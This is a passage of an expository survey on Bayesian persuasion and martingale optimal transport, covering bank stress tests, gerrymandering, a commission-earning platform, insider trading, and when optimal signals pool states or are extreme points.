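Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study a regulator who knows the quality of banks' assets and decides what to tell the market. After the test result, the market offers each bank a price x equal to the expected quality ω of its asset. A bank suffers a run if its cash falls below a threshold. A strong bank may therefore sell at a discount to avoid the risk of a bad outcome, but only down to its reservation price. Revealing everything removes this insurance, because buyers pay a weak bank only what its asset is worth. Revealing nothing can also fail, because the average price may be too low to meet any bank's needs.

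Suppose the threshold is 5. There are 10 banks with assets worth 10, which sell for 6 or more, and 10 with assets worth 7, which sell for 5 or more. There are also 20 weak banks with assets worth 4 and 20 with assets worth 1. The average is 4.5, so a single pool would save nobody. The regulator can use the strong banks to support the weak ones in two ways.

| | sold at 6 | sold at 5 | weak banks saved |
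|---|---|---|---|
| weakest with strongest | 10 worth 10, 8 worth 1 | 10 worth 7, 20 worth 4 | 28 |
| weakest with less strong | 10 worth 10, 20 worth 4 | 10 worth 7, 5 worth 1 | 25 |

Saving a weak bank uses up the difference between the price and its asset's value. Raising the price from 5 to 6 increases that difference by a quarter for a bank worth 1, from 4 to 5, but doubles it for a bank worth 4, from 1 to 2. So the regulator should put the weakest banks it means to save into the pool with the higher price, which the strongest banks require. The result is single-dipped. The banks worth 1 and 10 sell at 6, and those worth 4 and 7 sell at 5.

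The regulator's payoff in this model is discontinuous, so the theory for smooth payoffs doesn't cover it. Kolotilin and colleagues still recover Goldstein and Leitner's pattern, using a swap that keeps both prices fixed, but they doubt that anyone could design a real test that pools only the weakest banks with the strongest. Goldstein and Leitner give conditions under which full disclosure, no disclosure or a simple cutoff is best.

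Not every model of bank supervision favours extremes. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams study whether regulators should reveal the models behind their tests. Banks can game a model they know, but secrecy may lead them to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. In their setting, the best disclosure is single-peaked.

Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras find nested pairs in a lemons market. If the designer maximizes a weighted average of price and surplus, negative assortative pooling remains the only optimal signal as long as the weight on price is high enough. With more weight on surplus, other signals become optimal too.

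### Electoral districts

In gerrymandering, voters correspond to states and districts to messages. The party drawing the map must assign every voter to one of several equal-sized districts, so the mix of voters, averaged over districts, matches the electorate. Let ω measure how strongly a voter leans towards the party, and suppose a national swing of unknown size against the party occurs on election day. For each district, let x be the largest swing the party can survive there, and let u(x, ω) be the share of type-ω voters who still support the party at that swing, minus one half. Then u averages zero across the district. The party's payoff from the district is the probability that the swing is at most x. For a given x, this doesn't depend on who lives in the district, so the voters matter only through u.

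In an example with eight equally large groups, numbered 1 to 8, group ω supports the party as long as the swing is at most ω. The party wins ties and must form four districts of two groups each. Pairing group 8 with either group 7 or group 1 gives a district that the party wins at swings up to 8. The party should therefore pair each of its four best groups with one of the four worst, which gives districts it wins at swings up to 8, 7, 6 and 5. When votes are this predictable, it doesn't matter which of the worst groups is paired with which of the best.

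The payoff's dependence on the true state matters once votes are noisy. *Optimal Gerrymandering* (Friedman and Holden, 2008) studies a party that observes only a noisy signal of each voter's preferences. It shows that, under mild regularity conditions, the party should group its most extreme supporters with similarly extreme opponents, and that these are the districts it is most likely to win. The usual advice is to pack extreme opponents into districts the party expects to lose and to spread supporters evenly over winnable ones. The second part, called cracking, is never optimal under these conditions.

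Kolotilin and colleagues derive this single-dipped pattern from the condition that u becomes more convex in ω as x rises, in the sense given above. In electoral terms, moderate voters respond more to the national swing than extreme voters do. One more supporter is therefore less likely to decide a district of moderates than a district split evenly between extremes, so the party puts its more favourable voters in the polarised districts. The condition doesn't determine whether the party should pair everyone, and in some cases the best plan gives the strongest opponents their own districts and pairs only the remaining voters, which is closer to the usual advice.

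### Receivers with evidence of their own

In Guo and Shmaya's 2019 model, the sender wants the receiver to accept a proposal in every state, but the receiver wants to accept only if the state ω exceeds a threshold. The receiver has private evidence t about ω, and a higher t is worse news. After each message, the receiver accepts if t is at most some cutoff, and that cutoff is the action x. The sender's payoff V(x, ω) is the probability that t is at most x in state ω. It depends on ω because the receiver tends to have worse evidence when ω is low.

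Here the best signals are single-peaked. Each message pools a favourable state with an unfavourable one, and the sender uses pairs near the threshold to persuade pessimistic receivers and more extreme pairs for receivers who already hold good evidence. When the two states are far apart, bad private evidence strongly indicates the unfavourable one, so a pessimistic receiver will accept only if the message contains very little of it. When both states are close to the threshold, the same evidence hardly distinguishes them, so the sender can include much more of the unfavourable state.

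If the prior has a positive density, the pairs are nested. A receiver with given evidence accepts the proposal when the state lies in an interval around the threshold, and a pessimist's interval lies inside an optimist's. Kolotilin and colleagues obtain the single-peaked pattern by moving mass among three states so that one action stays fixed and the other rises.

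## What should the sender reveal when the state has several dimensions?

Describing the state with two numbers instead of one can sometimes turn a payoff that depends on the true state into one that doesn't. For the seller who earned x/ω, the expected payoff after a message is x times the average of 1/ω. With (ω, 1/ω) as the state, this becomes x₁x₂, the product of the two posterior means. Similarly, xω² becomes x₁x₂ for the state (ω, ω²). Malamud, Cieslak and Schrimpf (2021) point out in *Optimal Transport of Information* that sums of such products can approximate any continuous payoff V(x, ω), though this takes more dimensions.

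The methods for one-dimensional states don't extend directly to several dimensions. Points in a plane have no natural order from low to high, so the sender cannot simply reveal low states and pool high ones, and no one-dimensional integral can test convex order.

### A platform that earns commissions

In Rayo and Segal's 2010 model, the sender knows both what a product is worth to the buyer and what a sale is worth to the sender. Wang works out a version in which the sender is a platform. Let ω₁ be the product's value to a consumer and ω₂ the platform's commission on a sale, with (ω₁, ω₂) uniform on the unit square. The consumer has a private cost of buying, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the state, and buys if the expected value x₁ is at least that cost. The consumer therefore buys with probability x₁, and the platform's expected payoff is v(x) = x₁x₂, where x₂ is the expected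 commission.

Suppose the platform pools two equally likely products, a and b. Its average payoff changes by

−(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)/4.

Pooling two products raises the platform's payoff if one has the higher value and the other the higher commission. For example, a product with value 0.9 and commission 0.1 earns 0.09 if the platform reveals it, and so does a product with value 0.1 and commission 0.9. If the platform pools them, they earn 0.25 on average. If one product has both the higher value and the higher commission, pooling the two lowers the payoff.

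This suggests grouping products whose value and commission have the same sum, t. By symmetry, both posterior means are then t/2, so the platform earns E[t²]/4. Since t has mean 1 and variance 1/6, this is 7/24. The table compares this signal with others. A consumer with expected value x₁ gets an expected surplus of x₁²/2.

| signal | platform's payoff | consumer's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| reveal everything | 0.250 | 0.167 |
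| reveal nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| reveal whether the sum is above 1 | 0.278 | 0.139 |
| reveal the sum | 0.292 | 0.146 |

No signal does better, because the price function p̄(ω) = (ω₁ + ω₂)²/4 is convex and exceeds the payoff x₁x₂ by (x₁ − x₂)²/4, which is never negative. The expected payoff from any signal is therefore at most the average of p̄ under the prior, which is 7/24. The same function appeared in the seller's problem, where the state was (ω, 1/ω), the price was (ω + 1/ω)²/4, and the seller also revealed the sum of the coordinates.

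Every optimal signal for the platform reveals t and induces equal posterior means for value and commission, because any other signal leaves slack in one of the two inequalities. The platform can add information that doesn't change these means, such as the size of the gap between value and commission. No signal with finitely many posterior means is optimal, since t takes a continuum of values. Still, a signal with only two messages, announcing whether the sum is above 1, gives two-thirds of the gain.

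Each pool is a line and has probability zero, whereas a pooled interval in one dimension has positive probability. The lines are also the irreducible components of this G and F, and there are uncountably many of them. In any martingale coupling of G and F, the expected squared difference between ω₁ + ω₂ and x₁ + x₂ equals E[(ω₁ + ω₂)²] − E[(x₁ + x₂)²]. This is zero because p̄ has the same average under G as under F, so every martingale coupling keeps mass on its own line.

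### Building prices from tangent planes

The platform's price function came from a convenient identity. Dworczak and Kolotilin give a construction for any payoff v with continuous first derivatives. We guess the set S of posterior means that an optimal signal induces. At each x in S, we draw the plane that is tangent to the graph of v, and we set the price of a state to the height of the highest plane there:

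p(ω) = max over x in S of v(x) + ∇v(x)·(ω − x),

where ∇v(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of v. The gradient plays the part of the martingale multiplier q(x). If the states leave gaps, we fill in the price of a mean inside a gap with the lowest average price of any mixture of states that has that mean.

Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that a signal with support S is optimal if and only if the price is at least v at every possible mean and the signal sends each state only to means whose tangent plane is highest at that state.

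For the platform's payoff, the plane that touches the graph at x has height

ω₁ω₂ − (ω₁ − x₁)(ω₂ − x₂)

at the state ω. If we guess that S is the diagonal, the plane at (z, z) has height z(ω₁ + ω₂) − z². The highest of these planes is the one with z equal to half the sum, so the construction produces both the price (ω₁ + ω₂)²/4 and the rule that the platform should reveal the sum.

Revealing only whether the sum is above 1 is not optimal. This signal induces the means (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3), whose planes cross where the sum is 1, so it assigns each state to the message with the higher plane. But at (1/2, 1/2) both planes have height 2/9, below the payoff of 1/4, so the sender could gain by adding a message there. Malamud and colleagues show that when the sender is limited to a fixed number of messages, at least one optimal signal partitions the states. If the receiver acts on the mean,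 each message covers a convex polygon on which its plane is the highest.

The tangent planes also explain when pools are convex without such a limit. Because p is convex and lies on or above each plane, the states where it equals a given plane form a convex set. If each plane touches v at only one mean in S, the sender must send all the states in the interior of that set to that mean. Dworczak and Kolotilin turn this into the condition that no two distinct points have the same tangent plane while v stays on or below the straight segment joining them. If this condition holds, the prior has a density, and the states fill a convex set, then exactly one joint distribution of x and ω is optimal, and it partitions the states into convex pools.

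A payoff with two equally high, smooth peaks fails the condition, since one horizontal plane touches both. A sender may then want to send the same states sometimes to one peak and sometimes to the other, as with bi-pooling on the line. In *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction*, Malamud and Schrimpf show that pools are convex under a stronger condition, that v never has the same gradient at two points. On the line, this condition would exclude S-shaped payoffs, even though upper censorship is optimal for them and its pools are convex. The platform's payoff satisfies both conditions, because its gradient at x is (x₂, x₁).

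### Quadratic payoffs

Any quadratic payoff v in two means can be written as λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² by rotating the axes, apart from linear terms that don't affect the solution. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ are its eigenvalues. If neither is negative, v is convex and the sender should reveal everything. If neither is positive, v is concave and the sender should reveal nothing. For example, x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² has eigenvalues 3/2 and 1/2, so full disclosure is optimal, whereas x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂² has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so neither rule applies.

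When the signs differ, the sender gains from uncertainty about one direction and loses from uncertainty about the other. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that a change of coordinates turns every such payoff into x₁x₂, and they rewrite the product to bring out the conflict. For any a > 0,

x₁x₂ = (1/a) [((ax₁ + x₂)/2)² − ((ax₁ − x₂)/2)²].

The sender wants to reveal as much as possible about the sum aω₁ + ω₂ and as little as possible about the difference aω₁ − ω₂. These goals usually conflict, because learning the sum usually changes the expected difference. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that revealing the sum is optimal if and only if the expected difference is the same whatever the sum, in which case the posterior means lie on a straight line of slope a. The weight a is then the standard deviation of ω₂ divided by that of ω₁.

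For example, let the states be uniform on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 4). Each line of constant 2ω₁ + ω₂ crosses the triangle in a segment whose midpoint has ω₂ = 2ω₁. The means therefore lie on a line of slope 2, and revealing 2ω₁ + ω₂ is optimal. This earns 2.25, compared with about 2.17 for full disclosure and 2 for no disclosure. If the platform's commissions ran only from 0 to 0.1, it should reveal ω₁ + 10ω₂, which gives the two quantities equal influence.

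For other priors, the means lie on a curve. If the sender induced two means, a and b, with a₁ > b₁ and a₂ < b₂, merging the two messages would raise the payoff, by the same calculation as for two products. So the means that an optimal signal induces form a monotone set, in which no mean is higher than another in one coordinate and lower in the other.

Dworczak and Kolotilin add that, when the states fill a convex region, the set must stretch across that region. Suppose some possible mean y were, compared with each induced mean x, either strictly higher in both coordinates or strictly lower in both. Then (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂) would be positive for every x, so every tangent plane would be lower than v at y, and the price would fail its first check. The set can therefore have only horizontal or vertical gaps.

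If the set is the graph of a smooth increasing function f, the tangent planes give the pools too. The plane at (t, f(t)) has height ω₁f(t) + ω₂t − tf(t). A state belongs to the pool at t only if this height is greatest at t, so its derivative with respect to t must be zero:

ω₂ = f(t) − f′(t)(ω₁ − t).

This is a line through the mean (t, f(t)) with slope −f′(t). The sender still reveals a weighted sum, but the weight changes from pool to pool. We find f by requiring each pool's average state to lie on the curve, a condition that depends on the prior.

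### What dimension reduction means

When the state has two dimensions and the payoff is quadratic, the sender reduces the state's two coordinates to one position on a curve. Malamud and Schrimpf study how far this generalises. They assume that the prior has a density and the payoffs are smooth, and they allow the set of states to be unbounded.

They first prove that some optimal signal is deterministic. The proof begins with a sender who has K messages. When the receiver acts on the mean, each message has a plane over the state space, and a best signal gives each state the message whose plane is highest there. Two different planes are equally high only on a set of probability zero, so the sender has no reason to randomise. If two messages share a plane, a tiny change in the payoff separates them. The difficult step is to let K grow, because finer and finer partitions can approach a random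 signal.

Malamud and Schrimpf also state the result for some receivers who don't act on the mean. This is hard to reconcile with an example by Kolotilin and colleagues, in which the prior has a density and the unique optimal signal randomises, unless the example violates the smoothness conditions. The results below are for receivers who act on the mean.

Malamud and Schrimpf describe the optimal signal as a transport plan. The cost of moving a state ω to a mean x is

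c(x, ω) = v(ω) − v(x) − ∇v(x)·(ω − x),

which is what the sender would earn by revealing ω, less the height of the tangent plane at x. If v is convex, this cost is never negative and works like a distance, known as the Bregman divergence. For the platform it is (ω₁ − x₁)(ω₂ − x₂), which can be negative. Under an optimal signal, every state goes to the cheapest point in the set of induced means, at a cost of at most zero. Conversely, suppose that every possible mean has a point of S within reach at a cost of at most zero. If sending each state to its cheapest point makes every point the average of the states it receives, the signal is optimal. When the states fill a convex set, this is the tangent-plane test in other notation, since the cheapest point is the one with the highest plane.

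When G is optimal, the signal also solves the ordinary transport problem between G and F, so no coupling of the two has a lower average cost, even one that breaks the martingale condition. Kramkov and Xu were the first to prove this, for the product payoff. The property is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. Revealing nothing always has it, because only one coupling is then possible, but for the product payoff, revealing nothing is optimal only when all the states lie on a line that doesn't slope upwards.

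The dimension of the set of means depends on how v curves. At each mean, the matrix of second derivatives of v has one eigenvalue for each dimension. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which v curves upwards, so the sender likes risk in that direction. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that the means near a given point lie on a surface whose dimension is at most the number of nonnegative eigenvalues there. The dimension of each pool is at most the number of nonpositive eigenvalues.

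The bound on the dimension of pools follows from the tangent planes. Within a pool, the price equals the plane that touches v at the pool's mean, and v never exceeds the price. So v cannot curve upwards at the mean in any direction along which the pool extends. If the Hessian of v has a positive eigenvalue everywhere, every pool has a lower dimension than the state space and has probability zero.

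For a quadratic payoff we can also see why the means form a surface. Suppose v(x) = x₁² + x₂² − x₃². Merging two messages with means a and b doesn't pay only if

(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² ≥ (a₃ − b₃)².

If two means agree in the first two coordinates, they must agree in the third, so x₃ is a function of x₁ and x₂. The means therefore lie on a surface, and each pool is at most a line segment. With x₁² − x₂² − x₃², the means lie on a curve and the pools can be two-dimensional. The number of messages is infinite in both cases, but the sender needs two numbers to specify a message in the first case and only one in the second.

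The surface can also close on itself. Let the state be uniform on a disc of radius 1, and let the payoff be v = s² − s⁴, where s is the distance of the posterior mean from the centre. The sender wants the posterior mean to be away from the centre, but not too far. Revealing only the direction of the state pools all states on the same radius. Their average distance from the centre is 2/3, so the posterior means form a circle of radius 2/3. The sender earns 4/9 − 16/81 = 20/81, or about 0.247, compared with 1/6 under full disclosure and 0 under no disclosure.

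To prove that this is optimal, we can write v as s²(1 − s)(1 + s). The factor s²(1 − s) is at most 4/27, its value at s = 2/3, so p̄ = (4/27)(1 + s) is never below v. The function p̄ is convex and linear along each radius, and its average under the prior is (4/27)(1 + 2/3) = 20/81.

This signal hides how extreme the state is. Malamud and Schrimpf show that the same happens whenever v eventually curves downwards along every ray from the origin and the states can lie anywhere. The induced means then stay within a bounded region that doesn't depend on the prior. Under a quadratic payoff with eigenvalues of both signs, the surface extends without limit and the sender always reveals something about how extreme the state is, so results from quadratic examples may not hold for other payoffs.

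If consumers' costs have a general distribution function H, the platform's payoff is x₂H(x₁). Wherever H is smooth and increasing, the payoff's Hessian has exactly one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so the means still lie on a curve. But the arguments that this curve is increasing and that pools slope downwards relied on uniform costs.

The assumptions behind these results differ in several ways.

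| | Dworczak and Kolotilin | Malamud and Schrimpf | Kramkov and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| payoff | v with continuous first derivatives | smooth v with limited growth | x₁x₂ |
| states | closed and bounded set | may be unbounded | may be unbounded |
| prior | any for the tangent-plane test, a density for convex pools | a density | any with finite second moments |
| deterministic optimum | unique under the condition on shared planes | exists | exists if no strictly decreasing Lipschitz curve has positive probability |

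Dworczak and Kolotilin's framework does not cover normally distributed states, which are common in applications, because such states are unbounded and x₁x₂ is not Lipschitz on the whole plane. It does cover priors with finitely many states, for which the sender may have to randomise.

### The same problem in insider trading

The product payoff also comes up in a market where nobody commits to a signal. Rochet and Vila studied this market in 1994, as a variant of Kyle's classic model of insider trading, and Kramkov and Xu connected it to martingale transport. Let ω₁ be the total order of uninformed traders and ω₂ the final value of an asset. An insider knows both. A market maker sees only the total order r, which includes the insider's own order of r − ω₁, and sets the price f(r) equal to the expected value of the asset given r. The insider's profit is

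(r − ω₁)(ω₂ − f(r)).

The insider's profit is the negative of the transport cost c(x, ω) for x = (r, f(r)). So an insider who maximises profit sends the state (ω₁, ω₂) to the point on the graph of the pricing rule that minimises this cost, as an optimal signal would.

The martingale condition follows from the behaviour of the two sides. The market maker's rule gives E[ω₂ | r] = f(r). The insider's first-order condition is

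ω₂ − f(r) = f′(r)(r − ω₁),

which is the equation for a pool. Averaging it over all the states that lead to r makes the left-hand side zero, so E[ω₁ | r] = r if f′(r) is positive. The insider's expected order, given the total, is therefore zero.

Suppose uninformed orders are normal with a standard deviation of 100 shares, and the asset's value is independent and normal with a standard deviation of $2. The slope of f is then 2/100, so the price rises by 2 cents for every share in the total order. If the asset is worth $3 more than expected and uninformed traders buy 50 shares, the insider buys another 50. The price rises by $2, and the insider makes $1 a share, or $50. If the asset is worth only $1 more than expected and uninformed traders buy 150 shares, the insider sells 50 and again makes $50. The total order is 100 shares in both cases, so the market maker cannot tell them apart. Averaged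 over all asset values and uninformed orders, the insider makes $100.

Since the expected profit equals E[x₁x₂] − E[ω₁ω₂], the equilibrium gives the insider the highest expected profit that any martingale coupling allows. In the dual problem, the equilibrium pricing rule is the increasing rule that minimizes the average profit of an insider who knows the rule. The optimal price of a state is ω₁ω₂ plus the insider's profit in that state.

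Kramkov and Xu prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when their backward problem has a deterministic optimal signal. Such a signal exists if the prior puts no probability on the graph of any strictly decreasing Lipschitz function. Decreasing graphs matter because pools slope downwards. The condition is not necessary, since the state (ω, 1/ω) lies on a decreasing curve and still has a deterministic optimal signal. If the distributions of ω₁ and ω₂ are also continuous, the optimal plan is unique. Rochet and Vila had required a continuous density on a bounded set.

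A similar ordering appears in option pricing when calls trade on two assets. Call prices determine each asset's distribution at each date, but not how the two prices move together. *Dimension Reduction in Martingale Optimal Transport* (Hiew, Lim and colleagues, 2023) considers contracts whose payoff is a sum over dates, where at each date a rise in one asset's price adds more to the payoff when the other's price is higher. Under mild conditions, the contract's highest possible value comes from a model in which the two prices rise and fall together at the first date, as if a single factor drove both. Using this fact in the computation cuts its running time by about 99 percent.

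Hiew and colleagues also give counterexamples with three or more assets, and ordering can fail in the same way in persuasion. Let v(x) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, and let the state be (0, 0, 1) or (3, 3, 0) with equal probability. The sender's expected payoff is 4.5 from revealing the state and 3.75 from pooling. Full disclosure is best, even though neither of the two means it induces is larger in every coordinate. The matrix of the quadratic form v has eigenvalues 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the means should still lie on a curve, but the coordinates need not all rise along it.

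Barycentric transport also leaves the earlier distribution free, but the objective is to match a target distribution μ. The problem is to find the distribution G below F in convex order that is closest to μ, measured by the average squared distance under the best coupling. *On the Quadratic Barycentric Transport Problem* (Gozlan, Le Gouic and Samson, 2025) studies the structure of the solutions. In persuasion terms, the sender wants the receiver's posterior means to have the distribution μ. This isn't mean persuasion, because the distance isn't an average of a fixed v(x) under G, but the proof that a G is optimal still uses a convex function f that has the same average under G as under F. States can mix within each region where f is linear, and no martingale coupling of G and F moves mass out of these regions.

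For example, suppose the two coordinates of the state are independent and normal with variance 1, and the target is normal with independent coordinates of variances 4 and 1/4. An optimal policy is to reveal the first coordinate completely and add enough noise to the second that its posterior mean has variance 1/4. The best G is always unique, unlike in mean persuasion.

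## How many posterior means are needed in each pooling region?

When the state is a single number, some optimal signal induces at most two posterior means in each interval that it pools. When the state has N dimensions, the natural guess is N + 1. Suppose a signal induces N + 2 means in one region. A change in their probabilities that preserves their total and their average must satisfy N + 1 linear equations in N + 2 unknowns, so a small nonzero change always exists. If the sender can make both this change and its reverse, then G is not an extreme point. Since some optimal G in mean persuasion is an extreme point, N + 1 means per region should be enough. The count is the same in Kamenica and Gentzkow's original problem, where beliefs over n states have n − 1 free dimensions and the sender never needs more than n posteriors.

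Whether the guess is right can depend on whether we define regions using the price function or the martingale couplings of G and F.

### Regions drawn from prices

An optimal signal pools states only where the price function is linear, so the natural pooling regions are the largest sets on which it is linear. Suppose the states fill a convex set, the prior has a density and v has continuous first derivatives. Then, by Theorem 8 of Dworczak and Kolotilin, there is an optimal signal for which, in almost every region, no posterior mean is a mixture of other means from the same region. If the states lie on a line, each of these regions has at most two means, because one of any three numbers lies between the other two.

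To prove the theorem, Dworczak and Kolotilin choose, among all optimal signals, one whose posterior means are closest to the origin on average. If some mean were a mixture of others in its region, the sender could shift probability from those others to it. The payoff would not change, because the price function is linear on the region and equals v at every induced mean. But the means would then be closer to the origin on average, which contradicts the choice of signal.

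In the plane, the theorem does not limit the number of means, because its condition holds for the corners of any polygon and for all the points of a circle. Dworczak and Kolotilin construct an example in which every optimal signal induces infinitely many means in one region. The disc from the last section, with a different payoff, is another such example. Let the state be uniform on a disc of radius 1, and let v = −(s² − 4/9)², where s is the distance of the posterior mean from the centre. The payoff is 0 on the circle of radius 2/3 and negative elsewhere. A signal that reveals only the direction of the state puts every mean on that circle and earns 0, so it is optimal. The optimal price is 0 for every state, so the whole disc is a single region.

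Every optimal signal must put each mean 2/3 from the centre, which is also the average distance of the states from the centre. When a signal pools states that lie in different directions, their mean is closer to the centre than they are on average. So every optimal signal reveals the direction, and its means fill the circle of radius 2/3.

The sender never mixes two radii in this example, but the price function is linear between them. Dworczak and Kolotilin note that regions defined by the price function can be too coarse in this way, and suggest using a finer partition from martingale transport. They expect that this partition might limit the sender to N + 1 means per region, but leave the question open because duality does not seem to help.

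### Regions drawn from couplings

On the line, mass cannot cross a point where the integrals of F and G are equal. In the plane, no simple family of convex functions can replace the call payoffs used in that test, so *Structure of martingale transports in finite dimensions* (Obłój and Siorpaes, 2017) uses all convex functions. If a convex function φ has the same average under G and F, then φ must be linear across the states that any martingale coupling sends to the same x. The component of x is, roughly, the largest convex set around x on which every such φ is linear. In the disc example, the distance from the centre is one such φ, and the components are the radii.

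Obłój and Siorpaes prove that the components partition the space, and that every martingale coupling pairs almost every x only with states in its own component or on its boundary. If G and F are normal, the component of x extends in exactly the directions in which F has more variance than G. For example, if the state has two independent normal coordinates and the sender reveals the first and adds noise to the second, the components are vertical lines.

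The average of two martingale couplings is also a martingale coupling, and it pairs each x with every state that either of the two pairs with x. De March and Touzi (2017) use this fact in *Irreducible convex paving for decomposition of multi-dimensional martingale transport plans* to prove that some martingale coupling spreads mass as widely as possible. For almost every x, the smallest closed convex set containing the states that this coupling pairs with x also contains the corresponding set for every other martingale coupling. Without its boundary, this largest set is the irreducible component, or cell, of x, and different cells never overlap.

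Wang gives an example with four states at the corners of the unit square. The prior puts probability 1/12 on (0, 0), 5/24 on (0, 1), 11/24 on (1, 0) and 1/4 on (1, 1). G puts 1/4 on each of four means, and only one martingale coupling exists.

| posterior mean | states pooled there | cell |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally likely | inside of the triangle with these corners |
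| (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally likely | open segment between them |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | the point itself |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | the point itself |

The cells have two, one and zero dimensions, and the segment is an edge of the triangle. Each cell contains one mean. This G is also an extreme point, even though it has four means in a plane. If G were the average of two feasible distributions, neither could put more than 1/4 on (1, 1), since only the state (1, 1) can produce that mean, so both would put exactly 1/4 there. The other three means do not lie on a line, so their total probability and their average determine each one's probability.

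When several couplings exist, we can't find the cells from only one of them. In an example by De March and Touzi, G puts 1/2 on each of (0, 0) and (1, 0), while F puts 1/2 on (0, 0), 1/4 on (2, 0) and 1/8 on each of (0, 1) and (0, −1). One coupling leaves the mass at (0, 0) where it is and spreads the mass at (1, 0) over the other three states. Another sends half the mass at (0, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and splits the mass at (1, 0) between (0, 0) and (2, 0). An earlier construction by Ghoussoub, Kim and Lim uses a single coupling, and gives different regions for these two. The average of the two couplings gives the actual cells, which are the open segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and the interior of the triangle with vertices (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 0).

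The two couplings also assign different prior mass to the triangle. The state (0, 0) sends no mass to the mean (1, 0) under the first coupling and a quarter of the total mass under the second. On the line, each interval receives the same share of F under every coupling, but in several dimensions, states on a shared boundary can go to more than one cell.

The cells also depend on G. Obłój and Siorpaes study an example that we can read as a persuasion problem. The state is (t, 1) or (t, −1) with equal probability, and t is uniform between 0 and 1. If the sender reveals only t, the cells are uncountably many vertical segments. If the sender tosses a coin and reveals t only on tails, half the mass of G moves to (1/2, 0). A coupling can then spread this mass over all the states, so the segments merge into a single rectangle.

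### At most d + 1 means in a cell of d dimensions

A set of points is affinely independent if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Two distinct points are always affinely independent, and three are if they do not lie on a line. In d dimensions, an affinely independent set has at most d + 1 points. The total probability of such a set and its probability-weighted average determine the probability of each point.

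Wang's main theorem applies when the union of the boundaries of all cells with more than one point has prior probability zero. In that case, G is an extreme point exactly when the posterior means in almost every cell are affinely independent. A d-dimensional cell then contains at most d + 1 means, and a single-point cell reveals its state. The total number of means across cells can still be infinite, as it is for the platform on the unit square.

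For example, suppose the state is uniform on the square with corners (±1, ±1), and a signal reports one of the four quadrants. If the report is always correct, the means are (±1/2, ±1/2). Each quadrant is a cell with one mean, so G is an extreme point. Now suppose that with probability 1/3 the signal instead reports a quadrant chosen uniformly at random, regardless of the state. The means are then (±1/3, ±1/3). Every state can produce every report, so the whole square is a single cell. Four points in a plane are never affinely independent, so G is not an extreme point. It is an equal mixture of the distributions from two other signals, one revealing only whether ω₁ + ω₂ is positive and the other only whether ω₁ − ω₂ is positive.

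One direction of the theorem follows from averaging couplings. Suppose G is the average of two feasible distributions. The average of their couplings is a coupling for G, so the cells of each distribution lie within the cells of G. Because the boundaries have probability zero, every state inside a cell of G goes to a mean in the same cell. F therefore fixes the total probability and the average of both distributions in each cell. Both can use only the means that G uses there, so if these are affinely independent, both equal G.

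For the other direction, Wang has to show that if the means in a cell are not affinely independent, the sender can shift probability among them in some direction and in the reverse direction. In the square, this means moving probability from one diagonal pair to the other, or the reverse. The new distributions must stay below F in convex order, which requires an inequality for every convex function. On the line, the gap is bounded away from zero between the means, so a small enough change is always feasible. Wang proves a similar bound without using a gap.

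Within a single cell, let h(x) be a bounded function with E[h(x)] = 0 and E[h(x)x] = 0 under G. Multiplying the probabilities in G by 1 + εh or 1 − εh preserves the total probability and the average posterior mean. If G has infinitely many posterior means, h can be constant on each of d + 2 small neighbourhoods and zero elsewhere. Since the boundary of the cell has probability zero, some martingale coupling pairs almost every posterior mean with states from every part of the support of F.

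Wang chooses finitely many small groups of states such that, if we pick any one state from each group, the convex hull of the picked states contains every mean where h is not zero. For some c > 0, the coupling reaches each group with probability at least c from every mean in a set A that has positive probability under G.

Now take any convex function φ and any x in A. Subtract from φ a plane that touches it from below at x, and call the remainder R. It is convex and never negative. Its average over the states paired with x is

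g(x) = E[φ(ω) | x] − φ(x).

Each group has probability at least c, so it contains a state where R is at most g(x)/c. By convexity, R is also at most g(x)/c at every mean that h affects. The function h gives every plane an average of zero, so E[hφ] = E[hR], and the size of this average is at most E|h| g(x)/c. Averaging over the means in A gives

E[φ(ω)] − E[φ(x)] ≥ κ |E[h(x)φ(x)]|, where κ = c Pr(A)/E|h|.

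Because κ is the same for every φ, both new distributions satisfy every convex-order inequality when ε is small enough. G is their average, so it is not an extreme point.

### Signals with finitely many means

In *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2024) already covered the case where G has finitely many means and the prior has a density. They prove that if such a G is an extreme point, the states can be divided into convex sets so that, within each set, G is below F in convex order and its means are affinely independent. Their proof moves probability between individual means along a network, which works only if each mean has positive probability. Wang's h replaces these transfers, so the result also covers signals like the platform's, where each mean has probability zero.

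The two partitions can differ. In one of Wang's examples, the prior is uniform on six tiny discs, three at the corners of a triangle and three inside it. One signal pairs each corner disc with an inner disc, which gives three means. The pairs lie in thin strips that do not touch, so the strips satisfy the condition of Kleiner and colleagues with one mean each. But another coupling with the same G and F sends mass from every mean to all three corners, so there is only one irreducible component. Wang's condition is stricter here because it requires that the three means not lie on a line. The means satisfy this condition, so G is an extreme point.

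Kleiner and colleagues also prove that for any signal with K posterior means, there is a signal at least as informative about the mean that divides the states into at most K convex sets and reveals only the set. In the square, the signal that sometimes names the wrong quadrant and the more informative signal that always names the right one both have four means. A person who gathers information for their own decisions but can remember only K categories can therefore always use convex categories.

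### When the boundaries carry probability

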